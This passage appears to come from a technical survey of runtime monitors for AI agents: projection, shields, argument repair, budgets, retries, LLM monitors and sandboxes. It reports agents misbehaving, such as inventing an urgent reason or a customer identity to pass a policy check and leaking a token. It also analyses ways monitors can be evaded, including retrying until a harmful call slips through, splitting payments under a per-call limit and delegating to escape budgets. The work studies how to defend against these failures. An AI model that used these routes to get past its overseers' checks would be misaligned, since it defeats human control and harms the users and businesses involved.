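Projection moves an unsafe action to the edge of the safe set, and the next safe set from there is often small. After a few unsafe proposals in a row, few safe actions remained. Rounding errors also sometimes left the optimisation without a solution, so the system needed a fallback anyway.

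Krasowski and colleagues then tried subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the checker corrected an action. For both replacement and projection, this gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions of the training schemes they compared. The reward also exceeded the average for the unprotected learners. A constant penalty was enough, but they warn that on other tasks the penalty may need more careful tuning or may not work at all.

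Little of this ranking is likely to carry over to tool calls. In both tasks, a random safe action does little damage because the learner gets another chance a moment later, but an agent that sent a random permitted email would not get another chance. The problem with values at the edge of the allowed range is more relevant to agents, because a clamped value always lands exactly on the limit.

Later work hasn't settled the ranking either. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* cites the 2023 benchmark as evidence for replacement. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compared different ways of training with projection on four tasks, but did not test projection against replacement or masking. Penalties proportional to the size of the correction helped in most settings but slightly reduced performance in one navigation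 setting.

Markgraf and colleagues also describe "action aliasing", where projection turns many unsafe actions into the same safe one. Requests for refunds of $501 and $50,000 both become $500, although the second is far more alarming. A monitor that clamps should therefore log the original request as well as the result.

### Shields

In simple cases, a developer can write down the safe set directly. When safety depends on what happens several steps later, software can compute the set from a formal rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) calls a monitor built this way a shield.

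Software computes the shield by solving a game between the system, which chooses actions, and the environment, which chooses what happens in response. The system loses if the rule is ever broken. The software marks every state that breaks the rule, then every state from which the environment could force the game into a marked one, and repeats the second step until it finds no more. The unmarked states form the winning region, and the shield permits an action only if it keeps the game in that region.

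One of their examples is a water tank that must never run dry or reach 100 litres. Up to 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. Suppose the tank holds 94 litres and the learner wants to open the valve. A limit based only on the current level would allow this, but 6 more litres could flow in before the valve may close again, bringing the tank to 100. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres.

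Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties of their shields. Correctness means every run obeys the rule and the learner always has at least one permitted action. Minimal interference means the shield forbids an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, the action could lead to a violation whatever the learner did next. Both proofs depend on the model. If the pipe could actually deliver 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the tank to 102.

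Minimal interference also limits only when the shield steps in, not how much it changes the action. The version that corrects actions substitutes an arbitrary safe action, fixed in advance. Bielova and Massacci found the same gap in the theory of edit automata. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest narrowing it by having the learner submit a ranked list of actions, so that the shield can run the highest-ranked safe one. A customer-service agent could similarly propose a $900 refund and name a $500 refund as its second choice.

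Some shields tolerate a little risk. In Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, the risk of an action is the probability of eventually breaking the rule after taking it, even if every later choice is as safe as possible. With a threshold δ and a fallback *f* that the developer chooses, the shield works as follows:

executed action = *a* if risk(*s*, *a*) ≤ δ, and *f*(*s*, *a*) otherwise

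In one test, a learner had to cross slippery tiles beside lava. With a shield threshold of 1% or 0.1%, it earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell into the lava. Without a shield, it eventually scored reasonably well but kept falling in throughout training.

A threshold on each action doesn't cap the risk of a whole run. If an agent takes 100 actions, each with an independent 1% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

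Pranger and Könighofer's software also handles only small state spaces, because it has to list the states one by one. That is impossible for an agent with a mailbox, a file system and a web browser, so a shield for such an agent has to track only the facts that its rules mention.

### Booking a business trip

*MENTOR*, published in October 2026, takes this approach. Its running example is a company's travel manual with three rules. The agent must check the distance before booking anything. It may not book flights for trips under 500 km. It may book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat is available.

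A user asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason. The agent immediately tries to book a train. MENTOR blocks the call, quotes the rule about distance and suggests the exact call to check the distance. The agent makes that call and finds that the trip is about 700 km, so flying is allowed. It then tries to book business class. MENTOR blocks this too and suggests the same booking in economy, which the agent makes.

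The rules about order are in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. For a trip from *x* to *y*, the distance rule is:

¬booked(*x*, *y*) W checked(*x*, *y*)

The symbol ¬ means "not" and W means "weak until", so the rule forbids booking until the check has happened. If the check never happens, booking stays forbidden. MENTOR tracks each route separately, so checking Toronto to Chicago doesn't permit a booking to Montreal. As with Alshiekh and colleagues' shields, software turns these rules into a game and works out which calls are unsafe at each point.

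The rules about arguments go to a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions. For the flight, the conditions are:

origin = Toronto, destination = Chicago, and (class ≠ business, or business class is allowed)

Because the first two conditions fix the route, the solver can change only the cabin. This avoids having to define "closest", since the rules state which parts of the call must stay the same and the solver looks for permitted values for the rest.

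MENTOR normally offers the repaired call to the agent instead of running it, so the agent knows what it has booked and can tell the user. If the developer has access to the model's probabilities for its next piece of text, MENTOR can also use masking, which sets the probability of text that would complete an unsafe call to zero and raises the probability of text that leads to a useful one.

MENTOR's suggestion of economy class makes a difference on this kind of task. In a similar flight-booking task, a rival system, AgentSpec, blocked the business-class request in 13 of 20 runs without suggesting an alternative, and in 5 runs the agent booked no flight. In runs without a shield, the booking tool rejected business class with a message that it required an urgent reason, and agents often invented one. MENTOR's suggestion gives the agent an easier option. In one run the agent invented a reason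 anyway, and MENTOR blocked the call because the user had never given one.

The evaluation ran every task five times. The table shows two success rates for each of two commercial models, without and with MENTOR. "All five" is the share of tasks on which every run succeeded, the paper's main measure of compliance. "Single run" is the share of all runs that succeeded.

| Type of task | GPT-5.4 mini, all five | GPT-5.4 mini, single run | Claude Haiku 4.5, all five | Claude Haiku 4.5, single run |
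|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% → 77% | 72% → 82% | 64% → 72% | 76% → 78% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% → 63% | 71% → 77% | 58% → 72% | 71% → 80% |
| Retail | 21% → 40% | 39% → 53% | 23% → 26% | 29% → 41% |
| Airline | 34% → 61% | 47% → 65% | 55% → 64% | 67% → 67% |

Weak models gained much more on another benchmark. Llama 3.1, a small open model, never passed all five runs of a banking task on its own, but with MENTOR it did so on 76% of tasks.

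MENTOR seems to improve consistency more than it extends what a model can do. The share of tasks on which at least one of five runs succeeded fell in five of the eight combinations in the table, for example from 95% to 86% for GPT-5.4 mini on Sneaky Sasquatch. Most of these drops are within the margin of error, but some may come from mistaken rules that block a correct solution every time. The experiments don't separate the effect of repaired arguments from that of reminders and rules about order.

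Checking a call's arguments can make an agent more successful as well as safer. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found this with small programs that check the arguments against the database. These programs can stop a wrong change that would have made the rest of the task impossible.

### How often is changing a value enough?

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) studied argument repairs in isolation. LEANGUARD checks tool calls against a policy written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The researchers replayed 1,613 calls that it had refused in customer-service tasks and searched for a small edit that would make each call acceptable.

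Only 252 of the refusals (about 16%) were due to an argument's value. The others required an earlier step, the customer's approval, a different tool or no call at all. The search found a provably permitted edit for 88 of the 252, typically in 2 milliseconds. In 64 of those 88, the edit sent a refund to the order's original payment method.

The agents never received these repairs, so the experiment doesn't show how much they would have helped. In 22 cases the agent later made the same change on its own, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. But an agent that finds the right correction is probably doing better on the task anyway.

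LEANGUARD also requires an edit to preserve what the user wanted. In one of the paper's examples, an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent proposes to spend 70 more. The search may reduce the 70 to the remaining 40, but only if the task allows a smaller amount.

### A half-paid invoice

Often a task can't be completed with a smaller amount. Suppose an agent has a limit of $1,000 per payment and proposes to pay a supplier's $1,200 invoice. The supplier ships the goods only after receiving the full amount and charges a late fee after Friday.

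If the monitor runs the call, the shop exceeds its own limit but gets the goods. If the monitor refuses, the money stays in the account and somebody can approve the payment before Friday. If it clamps the payment to $1,000, the shop has spent $1,000, has no goods and will soon owe a late fee. The agent may also mark the invoice as paid, in which case nobody will look at it again until the supplier complains.

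Let *v*(*x*) be the value to the user of running the call with amount *x*, where refusing has value 0. Clamping to a limit *L* is better than refusing only if *v*(*L*) > 0. For a legitimate refund, *v* rises with every dollar, but for the invoice it is negative for every amount between $0 and $1,200.

Claude Code's cap on how long a command may run can cause the same problem. The cap does little harm if it stops a set of tests early, but it may leave a database unusable if it stops a conversion halfway.

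Lowering the parameter must also reduce the harm. Cutting a fraudulent refund from $900 to $500 saves the shop $400, whatever the agent intended. But cutting an email's recipients from fifty to one doesn't help if the remaining recipient is the attacker.

An unreported clamp can also lead reviewers to blame the model for failures that the software caused. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) studied changes that software makes to calls on the way from the model to the tool. In a sample of 47,828 commands from real sessions, Claude Code's command-line tool changed 12% of the calls that contained code, special characters or long text. Reviews based on the agent's transcript attributed 95% of the failures to the model, although the software had caused more than half of them.

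The paper concludes that software should either run a correct call as intended or refuse it. That seems too strict when a smaller amount still helps, as with refunds, but it is a good reason to tell the agent about every clamp.

### Limits on running totals

A limit on each call doesn't limit the total. The refund agent can't send $900 at once, but it can send $500 and then $400, and neither call breaks the rule. A well-meaning agent might do this because it has learned the limit and wants to help the customer, and a subversive agent could do it repeatedly.

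To prevent this, the monitor needs a budget as well as a limit per call. If *L* is the limit per call, *B* is the total budget and *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ are the amounts already committed, the most that the next call may spend is:

min(*L*, *B* − (*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ))

Before each model response, *Concordat* (2026), a system for coordinating agents, clamps the response's maximum length to what remains of the agent's allowance.

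When a limit applies to an agent's total spending, the monitor must also count calls that haven't finished. Suppose an agent has spent 60 of its 100 units and proposes two payments of 40 at once. If the monitor checks each payment against only the 60 already spent, it allows both and the total reaches 140. *Agent libOS* (2026) prevents this by reserving the maximum each call could use, before the call starts, and correcting the figure afterwards. If it's unclear whether a call went through, the system counts the maximum unless it has a better measurement. This prevents overspending but can leave unspent money reserved after a crash.

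Agents can also hand work to other agents. If each new agent started with a fresh budget, an agent could spend without limit by delegating. In *Concordat*, the new agent's allowance comes out of the first agent's, so they can't spend the same money twice.

The developer also has to decide what the total should cover. A daily cap per customer doesn't stop an agent from refunding fifty customers who never bought anything, and if the shop runs ten agents, a cap per agent lets them refund ten times that amount between them.

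Sometimes the monitor must keep part of the budget for later steps, as in the water tank example. If a traveller has $1,000 for a return trip, a $950 outbound flight is within the budget but may strand them. If the flight home costs $300, the monitor has to limit the outbound flight to $700.

### Mistakes in the rule

A monitor can enforce a rule perfectly and still allow harm if the rule is wrong. An early version of *Concordat* accepted negative amounts, so an agent could have given another agent an allowance of −50. Correctly subtracting that amount from the first agent's allowance would have increased it by 50. The developers fixed this in the next version.

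MENTOR's business-class condition, as printed, has a similar weakness because it excludes only business class. If the booking tool also offers first class, a solver could satisfy the condition by upgrading the traveller to first class. The system suggested economy, but somebody has to make sure the full set of rules leads to that answer.

Language models translate MENTOR's manuals into formal rules, and the quality of the translation greatly affects how often an agent succeeds. The open model Qwen3 succeeded in all three runs on 64% of the operations tasks with rules written by Claude Opus 5, but on only 34% with rules written by a Claude Sonnet model.

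Another model converts the user's request and the tools' replies into facts that the rules can use. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 with the open model gpt-oss for this step, the share of Sneaky Sasquatch tasks on which Qwen3 passed all five runs fell from 80% to 2%. Without any shield, the share was 33%, so a shield that relies on wrong facts can be much worse than none.

LEANGUARD's proofs, like ARGUS's guarantees, depend on every call passing through the monitor and on the written policy being correct. The proofs also depend on accurate facts, and they can't show that the policy suits the work. Sankar and colleagues tested a policy that let agents read records but not change them, using planted and direct attacks. The policy cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also cut the success rate of ordinary tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%. For telecom tasks, which rarely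 required changes, the success rate of ordinary tasks stayed at about 75%, while that of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

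## What is gained by making the agent try again?

Most of the calls that LEANGUARD refused needed a change other than a new value. Resampling lets the agent choose that change, which it can often do better than the monitor because it has been following the whole task.

The software can ask for the new proposal in three ways. In a silent fresh draw, it runs the model again on the same text. Models choose their words partly at random, so a model that first proposed a $900 refund may now propose a referral to a supervisor. Running the model again this way gives the agent no help, but also no information about the monitor. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At temperature zero, the model will usually propose the same refund again.

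Refusing a call with a reason adds both the call and the reason to the model's context, which can change its next proposal even at temperature zero.

In regeneration under a constraint, software checks each proposal against a formal version of the rule while the model is still producing its answer, and passes on only a call that satisfies the rule.

### The arithmetic of retries

Let *p* be the chance that a proposal is harmful, *m* the share of harmful proposals that the monitor misses, and *f* its false-positive rate. A single attempt can end in three ways:

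- A harmful action runs, with probability *pm*.
- A harmless action runs, with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*).
- The monitor refuses, with probability *r* = *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

Suppose 5% of the agent's proposed actions are harmful, and the monitor misses 10% of those and wrongly refuses 1% of the others. With one attempt per step, a harmful action runs on 0.50% of steps. The monitor refuses the proposed action on 5.45% of steps, so some action runs on about 94.6%.

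Now let the agent retry until something passes, and assume that each attempt is independent of the ones before. The chance that a harmful action runs is the chance that it runs on the first attempt, plus the chance that it runs on the second after one refusal, and so on:

*pm* + *r*·*pm* + *r*²·*pm* + … = *pm* / (1 − *r*) = *pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

With these numbers, retries raise completion from 94.6% to 100%, while the chance of harm rises only from 0.50% to about 0.53%. The agent needs an average of only 1 / (1 − *r*), or about 1.06, attempts per step.

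Letting the agent retry increases the number of actions that run, because retries fill steps that a refusal would have left empty. It doesn't make those actions safer, since 0.53% of the actions that pass the monitor are harmful whether or not the agent may retry.

The risk grows quickly if the agent proposes harm more often. The table shows the chance that a harmful action runs, assuming the same monitor.

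| Share of proposals that are harmful | One attempt | Up to three attempts | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.50% | 0.53% | 0.53% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 8.3% | 9.2% |
| 100% | 10% | 27% | 100% |

A monitor that catches nine in ten harmful actions is weak protection against an agent that can keep trying. An agent that always proposes harm is caught three times in a row with probability 0.9³, or about 73%, so it gets a harmful action through within three tries about 27% of the time.

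### Attempts that depend on each other

The figure of 0.53% is right only if an agent that has just proposed something harmful is no more likely than any other to do so again. In practice, an agent that has been refused is more likely than others to propose harm again. Suppose that 5% of agents have read an attacker's instructions and always propose harm, while the other 95% never do. Then 5% of first proposals are still harmful, and the chance of harm with one attempt is still 0.50%. But the chance rises to 1.4% if agents are allowed three attempts, and to 5% if attempts are unlimited, which is more than nine times the 0.53% estimate.

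The monitor's verdicts depend on each other too. A program that checks exact conditions will give the same answer whenever it receives the same call in the same situation, so an agent gains nothing by repeating a refused harmful call. But repeating a harmless call that the monitor wrongly refused doesn't help either, so completion won't reach 100%.

*Reason Less, Verify More* shows how closely the results of repeated attempts at a task can be related. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini tried 50 airline customer-service tasks five times each and succeeded in 29.6% of the runs. If every run had independently had that chance of success, the agent would have succeeded all five times on about 0.2% of the tasks, but it did so on 8%. The agent was suited to only some of the tasks, and a new attempt at any of the rest was likely to fail as well.

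The paper also points out that a retry needs a trigger. In 78% of the failures, the agent left the database in the wrong state and no tool reported an error. How much resampling helps therefore depends on how well the monitor detects such failures.

### Regenerating a call under a formal rule

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* presents Agent-C, a system that constrains the agent's next attempt using rules a developer writes in a small formal language. For example, before the agent opens an order, it must have successfully looked up the user by email, and the order must belong to that user.

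Software translates the rule and the agent's history into logical formulas. Let τ be the history with the proposed call added at the end, and Ψ the rule. A solver then checks whether both can be true together:

the call may run if ⟦τ⟧ ∧ ⟦Ψ⟧ is satisfiable

Here ⟦ ⟧ marks the translation into logic and ∧ means "and". The formula is satisfiable if the session can continue in at least one way that obeys the rule. For example, a rule that the agent must close every file it opens doesn't forbid opening a file, since the agent can still close it later. If the agent tries to finish with the file open, no continuation can obey the rule, and Agent-C ends the session in an error state. Agent-C can't make the agent close the file, which is the same limit Schneider found for monitors that can only halt a program.

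When a call fails the check, the next step depends on how much access the developer has to the model. With an open model, Agent-C can read the probability of each possible next piece of text and rewind the model's output. If an argument has the wrong type, Agent-C regenerates only that argument. If the finished call breaks the rule, Agent-C rewinds to the point where the model chose the tool and generates from there.

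Companies that sell access to closed models don't usually provide all those probabilities, so Agent-C instead discards the whole forbidden call before it runs and prompts the model again with the full input. After a set number of failures, it adds an error message to the prompt listing possible reasons. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 at temperature zero, where repeating the same prompt changes little, so for that model the error messages probably accounted for much of the change between attempts.

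Rewinding is more effective than prompting again and wastes fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). With the small open model Qwen3-8B on retail tasks, rewinding discarded 18 tokens each time the software called the agent, compared with 257 for prompting again. It also completed 42% of the tasks instead of 37%.

The researchers proved that if the history obeys the rules, it will still obey them after any tool call that Agent-C returns. Every test run with Agent-C obeyed the rules, as the proof implies. The proof did not establish how much work the agents would still get done. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks that each model completed without breaking a rule, first without Agent-C and then with it.

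| Model | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 26% → 53% | 17% → 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77% → 80% | 42% → 44% |
| GPT-5 | 71% → 74% | 38% → 43% |

The gains are largest for the model that broke the most rules. Without Agent-C, Qwen3-32B obeyed the retail rules in only 38% of runs, and a run that breaks a rule can't count as a success on this measure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 already obeyed them in 93% of runs, so Agent-C had less to correct. The guarantee also makes tasks slower. With Qwen3-32B, an average task took 480 seconds instead of 333.

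Sometimes no permitted call will do what the user asks. In one test, a customer insists on a PayPal refund for an order she paid for by card, but the rules allow refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send the money to PayPal when it ran without Agent-C, but with Agent-C it declined and passed the case to a person. A constraint on tool calls still lets the agent reply in words when every version of the call is forbidden.

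### How Claude Code refuses

Few developers have a formal rule for everything a coding agent might do. Claude Code's automatic approval mode uses a language model as the monitor, which gives a reason when it refuses an action. The monitor skips most file reads and most edits to files inside the project, but it reviews most other actions, including shell commands and requests to websites.

The review has two stages. In the first, the model gives a single yes-or-no answer, under instructions to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is to block, the same model rereads the same material and reasons through the case before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is rarely needed.

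Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False positives in 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses among 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses among 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also clears some actions that the first stage was right to flag. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

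In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor detected that the action was dangerous but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes). That doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history, but the monitor sometimes treated such a request as permission.

The monitor sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the monitor to approve an action. A refused agent therefore gains nothing by arguing better, and has to propose a different action or get the user's permission.

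The agent receives the refusal as the result of its tool call, with an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. Anthropic reports that a false positive then leads to a single retry, after which the agent usually finds another way. If the 0.4% false-positive rate applies independently to each call, a session of 200 harmless calls has a 55% chance of at least one false refusal. If each refusal ended the session, the monitor would wrongly stop more than half of such sessions.

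According to Anthropic's current documentation, the reason given for a block in most sessions only names the rule that the monitor matched, such as "Data Exfiltration". But the agent's second proposal can still be easier to judge than its first. For example, the monitor blocks a command that deletes a folder named by a variable if it can't see the variable's value. If the agent proposes the deletion again with the folder's full path written out, the monitor can see which folder would be deleted and lifts the block.

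After 3 refusals in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code stops relying on the monitor and asks the user. The limit of 20 applies across the whole session, so it also catches an agent whose refusals are spread among harmless actions. If the monitor misses 17% of dangerous actions and each attempt is independent, an agent that proposes only dangerous actions would still have a 43% chance of getting one through before its third refusal. The real figure could be lower if the agent kept proposing the same action, since the monitor would probably judge the user's consent the same way each time.

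Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives newer figures for misses. In an experiment that also tested human reviewers, the monitor blocked 937 of 1,053 planted dangerous commands, a miss rate of 11%. In separate tests with synthetic attacks, the miss rate was 7% after Anthropic strengthened the monitor. These tests used different actions from the ones in March, so they don't show how much the monitor has improved on overeager behaviour. The article doesn't update the false-positive rate, but it says that at the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included at least one refusal.

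### Refusals that don't lead to safe work

Anthropic's account suggests that agents usually recover after an action is refused. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) found much less recovery in two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. The models handled simulated customer-service conversations from the benchmark τ-bench, with 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks. Each model ran every task three times in each of three arrangements, for 2,970 runs across both models.

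In the first arrangement, the agent's calls ran immediately. In the second, the same model also acted as a planner and a verifier, and the verifier could reject a call and tell the agent why. The third also gave the verifier the company's policy. The agent had up to three attempts per turn, and if the verifier rejected all three, the last call ran anyway.

Sah and colleagues counted safe successes separately from unsafe ones, in which the agent completes the task but breaks at least one rule. The table compares the first arrangement with the third.

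| Model and tasks | All successes | Safe successes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% → 23.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% → 21.5% | 0.0% → 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% → 25.3% | 0.7% → 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% → 5.5% | 2.6% → 2.9% |

Nearly all of GPT-OSS-20B's successes were unsafe, with or without the verifier. Yet the paper reports that the verifier intercepted 94% of this model's forbidden proposals in retail. These results are hard to reconcile, because stopping nearly every violation should have removed most of the unsafe successes.

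The most likely explanation is that the verifier missed the most common violation, in which the agent invents an identifier. In one run, a customer wanted to change a delivery address but was reluctant to give personal details. The agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the simulated shop accepted it. On its own, the call looks like a routine identity check. To catch the mistake, a verifier would need to check whether the name had come from the customer, and Sah and colleagues recommend using a program to do this.

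The paper puts recovery, meaning success after an intervention, at 21% for GPT-OSS-20B on the airline tasks and near zero on the retail tasks, though the zero for that model's safety refusals in retail comes from only three cases. The 21% is about the same as these models' already low success rate without any interruption. Runs with no refusals and no tool errors succeeded 21.3% of the time, compared with 18.7% for runs with refusals but no tool errors. Success fell to 7.7% only when a run had both. This doesn't prove that the combination caused the failures, since harder tasks may attract more errors, but refusals alone seem to have done little damage.

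The experiment also showed that an agent was more likely to be refused again after two consecutive refusals than after one. The verifier's refusals fell into 2,414 separate streaks of one or more, and over 95% of these ended after one refusal because the agent's next proposal passed. Fewer than 121 streaks reached a second refusal, and 28 reached a third. The chance of another refusal was therefore below 5% after the first and at least 23% after the second. In all 28 cases the verifier gave the same reason three times, and only one ended in success. Raising the limit to five or ten attempts would have achieved very little.

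The "tax" in the title refers to the extra tokens used by runs with a verifier, which used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many as runs without one. Most of the increase probably didn't come from retries. There were about 1.2 streaks of refusals per session, and each retry needs one new proposal and one new check, so retries account for perhaps 2 or 3 extra calls to the model. In the third arrangement, the total rose by 11 to 13 calls. The rest were for planning and for checking actions that the verifier approved.

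### Checks that raised success

*Reason Less, Verify More* found almost the opposite effect on a newer version of the same airline benchmark. Four small programs checked GPT-4o mini's calls against the database before any change took effect, and returned a reason for each call they rejected. The success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. With new random seeds and three times as many runs, it rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks on which the agent succeeded five times out of five rose from 8% to 26%.

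The main difference is what a refusal has to achieve. In both studies, a task succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. When a customer asks to cancel a ticket that the policy says can't be cancelled, the ticket should still be valid at the end. Blocking the cancellation keeps it valid, even if the agent never finds a better action. But when an agent changes an order without properly identifying the customer, the final database may still be correct, so blocking that call can't improve the success rate by itself. The agent still has to identify the customer and then make the change, which Sah and colleagues' agents rarely managed.

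The results fit this explanation. The program that checked cancellations refused 161 calls, all correctly, and accounted for nearly all of the improvement. In one task, a customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation. Agents with the check passed all 16 runs, while agents without it passed at most 1 in 16, because the program reads the booking directly instead of relying on what the customer says.

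On tasks where the checks refused something, the success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other tasks, the small rise could be due to chance. On one task, the agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five runs. Blocking a wrong change is often necessary for success, but the agent may still be unable to do the rest of the task.

The benefit of retrying also depends on the quality of the monitor. Sah and colleagues used the same small model as agent and verifier, so the verifier could easily miss the agent's mistakes. The programs in *Reason Less, Verify More* read the actual booking and needed no extra model calls. However, one that checked baggage changes refused 42 calls, 40 of them wrongly. Retrying does not help when such a program refuses a correct change.

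When tools already reject forbidden actions with a good error message, adding checks that also refuse them mostly adds false alarms. In a retail test with such tools, success fell from 40 of 64 runs to 37, largely because a bug in the added checks blocked corrected calls that the tools would have accepted.

The benefit may persist in stronger models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6% with the same four programs, but the researchers ran this test only once, and the lower end of the margin of error for the improvement is close to zero.

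### The block or the explanation?

*Reason Less, Verify More* doesn't separate the effect of the refusal from the effect of the reason given with it. The ARGUS experiments suggested that guidance helps weaker agents more than stronger ones. A study of coding agents tested the refusal and the reason separately.

*Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that edit code before they understand it. Its system, ECLoop, lists what the agent should examine before each kind of change, such as the other functions that call the one it wants to edit. If the agent proposes an edit too early, ECLoop holds the edit and tells the agent what is missing. A program checks each item against the commands the agent has run, so the agent can't satisfy an item just by claiming to have done the work.

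On 500 real software problems, ECLoop raised the success rate of GPT-5 mini from 56.2% to 68.0%, and that of MiniMax-M2.5, an open model, from 75.8% to 80.6%. Gains were similar when the researchers added ECLoop to OpenAI's Codex. Token use fell by 1% to 12%, because the agents spent less effort on unproductive edits. So a monitor can refuse calls without increasing token use.

The researchers then removed parts of the system and ran GPT-5 mini on 100 of the problems. The full version solved 68, compared with 63 without the guidance about missing evidence and 58 without the block. Both parts seem to help, though a difference of five problems could easily be due to chance. Replacing the precise list of conditions with a prose summary also reduced the total to 58, so vague advice may be little better than none.

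When the models reviewed and revised their finished work up to three times without new information, their success rate fell by 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points. ECLoop's refusals instead sent the agent to look at something it hadn't yet seen.

The refused edits were premature rather than harmful, and both models were presumably trying to solve the problem. An agent that wants a harmful result could gather all the required evidence and then propose the same edit. Xu and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence of how retries affect usefulness, but little evidence of how much deliberate harm retries prevent.

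### When the attempts run out

Every system that uses retries needs a rule for what happens if the agent never proposes an acceptable action. The systems described here have quite different rules.

| System | Limit | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, with a user present | 3 refusals in a row or 20 in total | Claude Code asks the user |
| Claude Code, running unattended | The same | The call doesn't run, and the agent carries on |
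| Agent-C | A number the developer sets | The call doesn't run, and the agent gets an error message |
| The verifier of Sah and colleagues | 3 proposals in a turn | The third proposal runs |
| ECLoop | 3 holds on the same change | The change goes ahead, and a log lists the missing evidence |

If an agent keeps proposing a harmful action, it makes a large difference whether the system refuses for good after the third attempt or runs the third proposal regardless. With a monitor that misses 10% of harmful proposals, the agent succeeds 27% of the time if the system refuses, and every time if it runs the third proposal.

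Running the last proposal can still be reasonable when a mistake is easy to undo. Edits to source code usually are, since developers keep earlier versions. Even so, Xu and colleagues trace the few problems that ECLoop made worse to changes it let through at the limit. In Sah and colleagues' experiment, the rule affected fewer than 1.5% of the runs with a verifier. The rule would not suit a shop's refund agent, which could get a $900 refund through by proposing it three times.

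Refusing an action permanently is safer, but it leaves an unattended agent with work it can't finish. In March 2026, Claude Code ended an unattended session when it reached the limit. It now keeps the refusal in place and lets the agent continue with other work, so one blocked upload no longer stops the rest of a night's work.

Handing the decision to a person works only if someone is there and knows how to interpret the handover. If the monitor wrongly refused 1% of harmless calls and its mistakes were independent, three harmless calls in a row would all be refused only one time in a million, so the user could treat a third refusal as a serious warning. But Anthropic's documentation says that repeated blocks usually mean the monitor lacks context about the user's systems. In that case, all three refusals come from the same mistake, and the monitor would keep refusing a legitimate action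 however often the agent tried.

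## What does running an action in a sandbox contain, and what does it leave exposed?

When a monitor keeps refusing a harmless call because it lacks context about the user's systems, one alternative is to run the call in a sandbox. The sandbox limits what the call can reach and damage, so less depends on whether the monitor judged it correctly. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's permission modes determine whether the agent has to ask before it acts, while the sandbox and any outer isolation determine what the action can reach once it runs.

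Developers use sandboxes in two ways. Under permanent confinement, the agent does all its work inside fixed limits, and its changes take effect immediately. For example, a coding agent may be allowed to edit only one folder. In staged execution, the action first runs on a copy, as when a refund runs against a test copy of the payment system. A person or program inspects the changes, and the system then applies them to the real system or discards them.

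### From file limits to virtual machines

When a coding agent runs a project's tests, the command starts a program, which may start others. Without a sandbox, any of these programs can do whatever the developer's account can do, including reading private keys, changing other projects and contacting any website. Each layer of isolation removes some of these abilities.

With file-system limits, the operating system checks every attempt to open a file against a list of permitted folders. By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets shell commands read most of the computer but write only inside the working folder. Codex has a similar setting that confines writing to the project. Because the operating system enforces the limit, it also applies to every program that a command starts. But the project itself stays exposed. If an agent deletes files there, the developer loses any work that isn't saved elsewhere.

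A network allowlist names the addresses that programs in the sandbox may contact. Claude Code sends traffic through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that passes on connections to approved domains and asks the user about new ones. Codex's local sandbox blocks network access unless the developer turns it on. An allowlist restricts where data can go but doesn't check what is sent. If a code-hosting site is on the list because the agent needs a library from it, the agent can also reach every other account on that site.

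Credentials determine what the agent can do on systems outside the sandbox, where file limits have no effect. An agent that holds the developer's database password can delete the database through a single permitted connection. Giving the agent its own credential, valid only for a test database or only for reading, prevents this. In one incident Anthropic logged, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. In the cloud version of Claude Code, the agent holds only a limited credential, and a proxy outside the sandbox checks each request before adding the real token.

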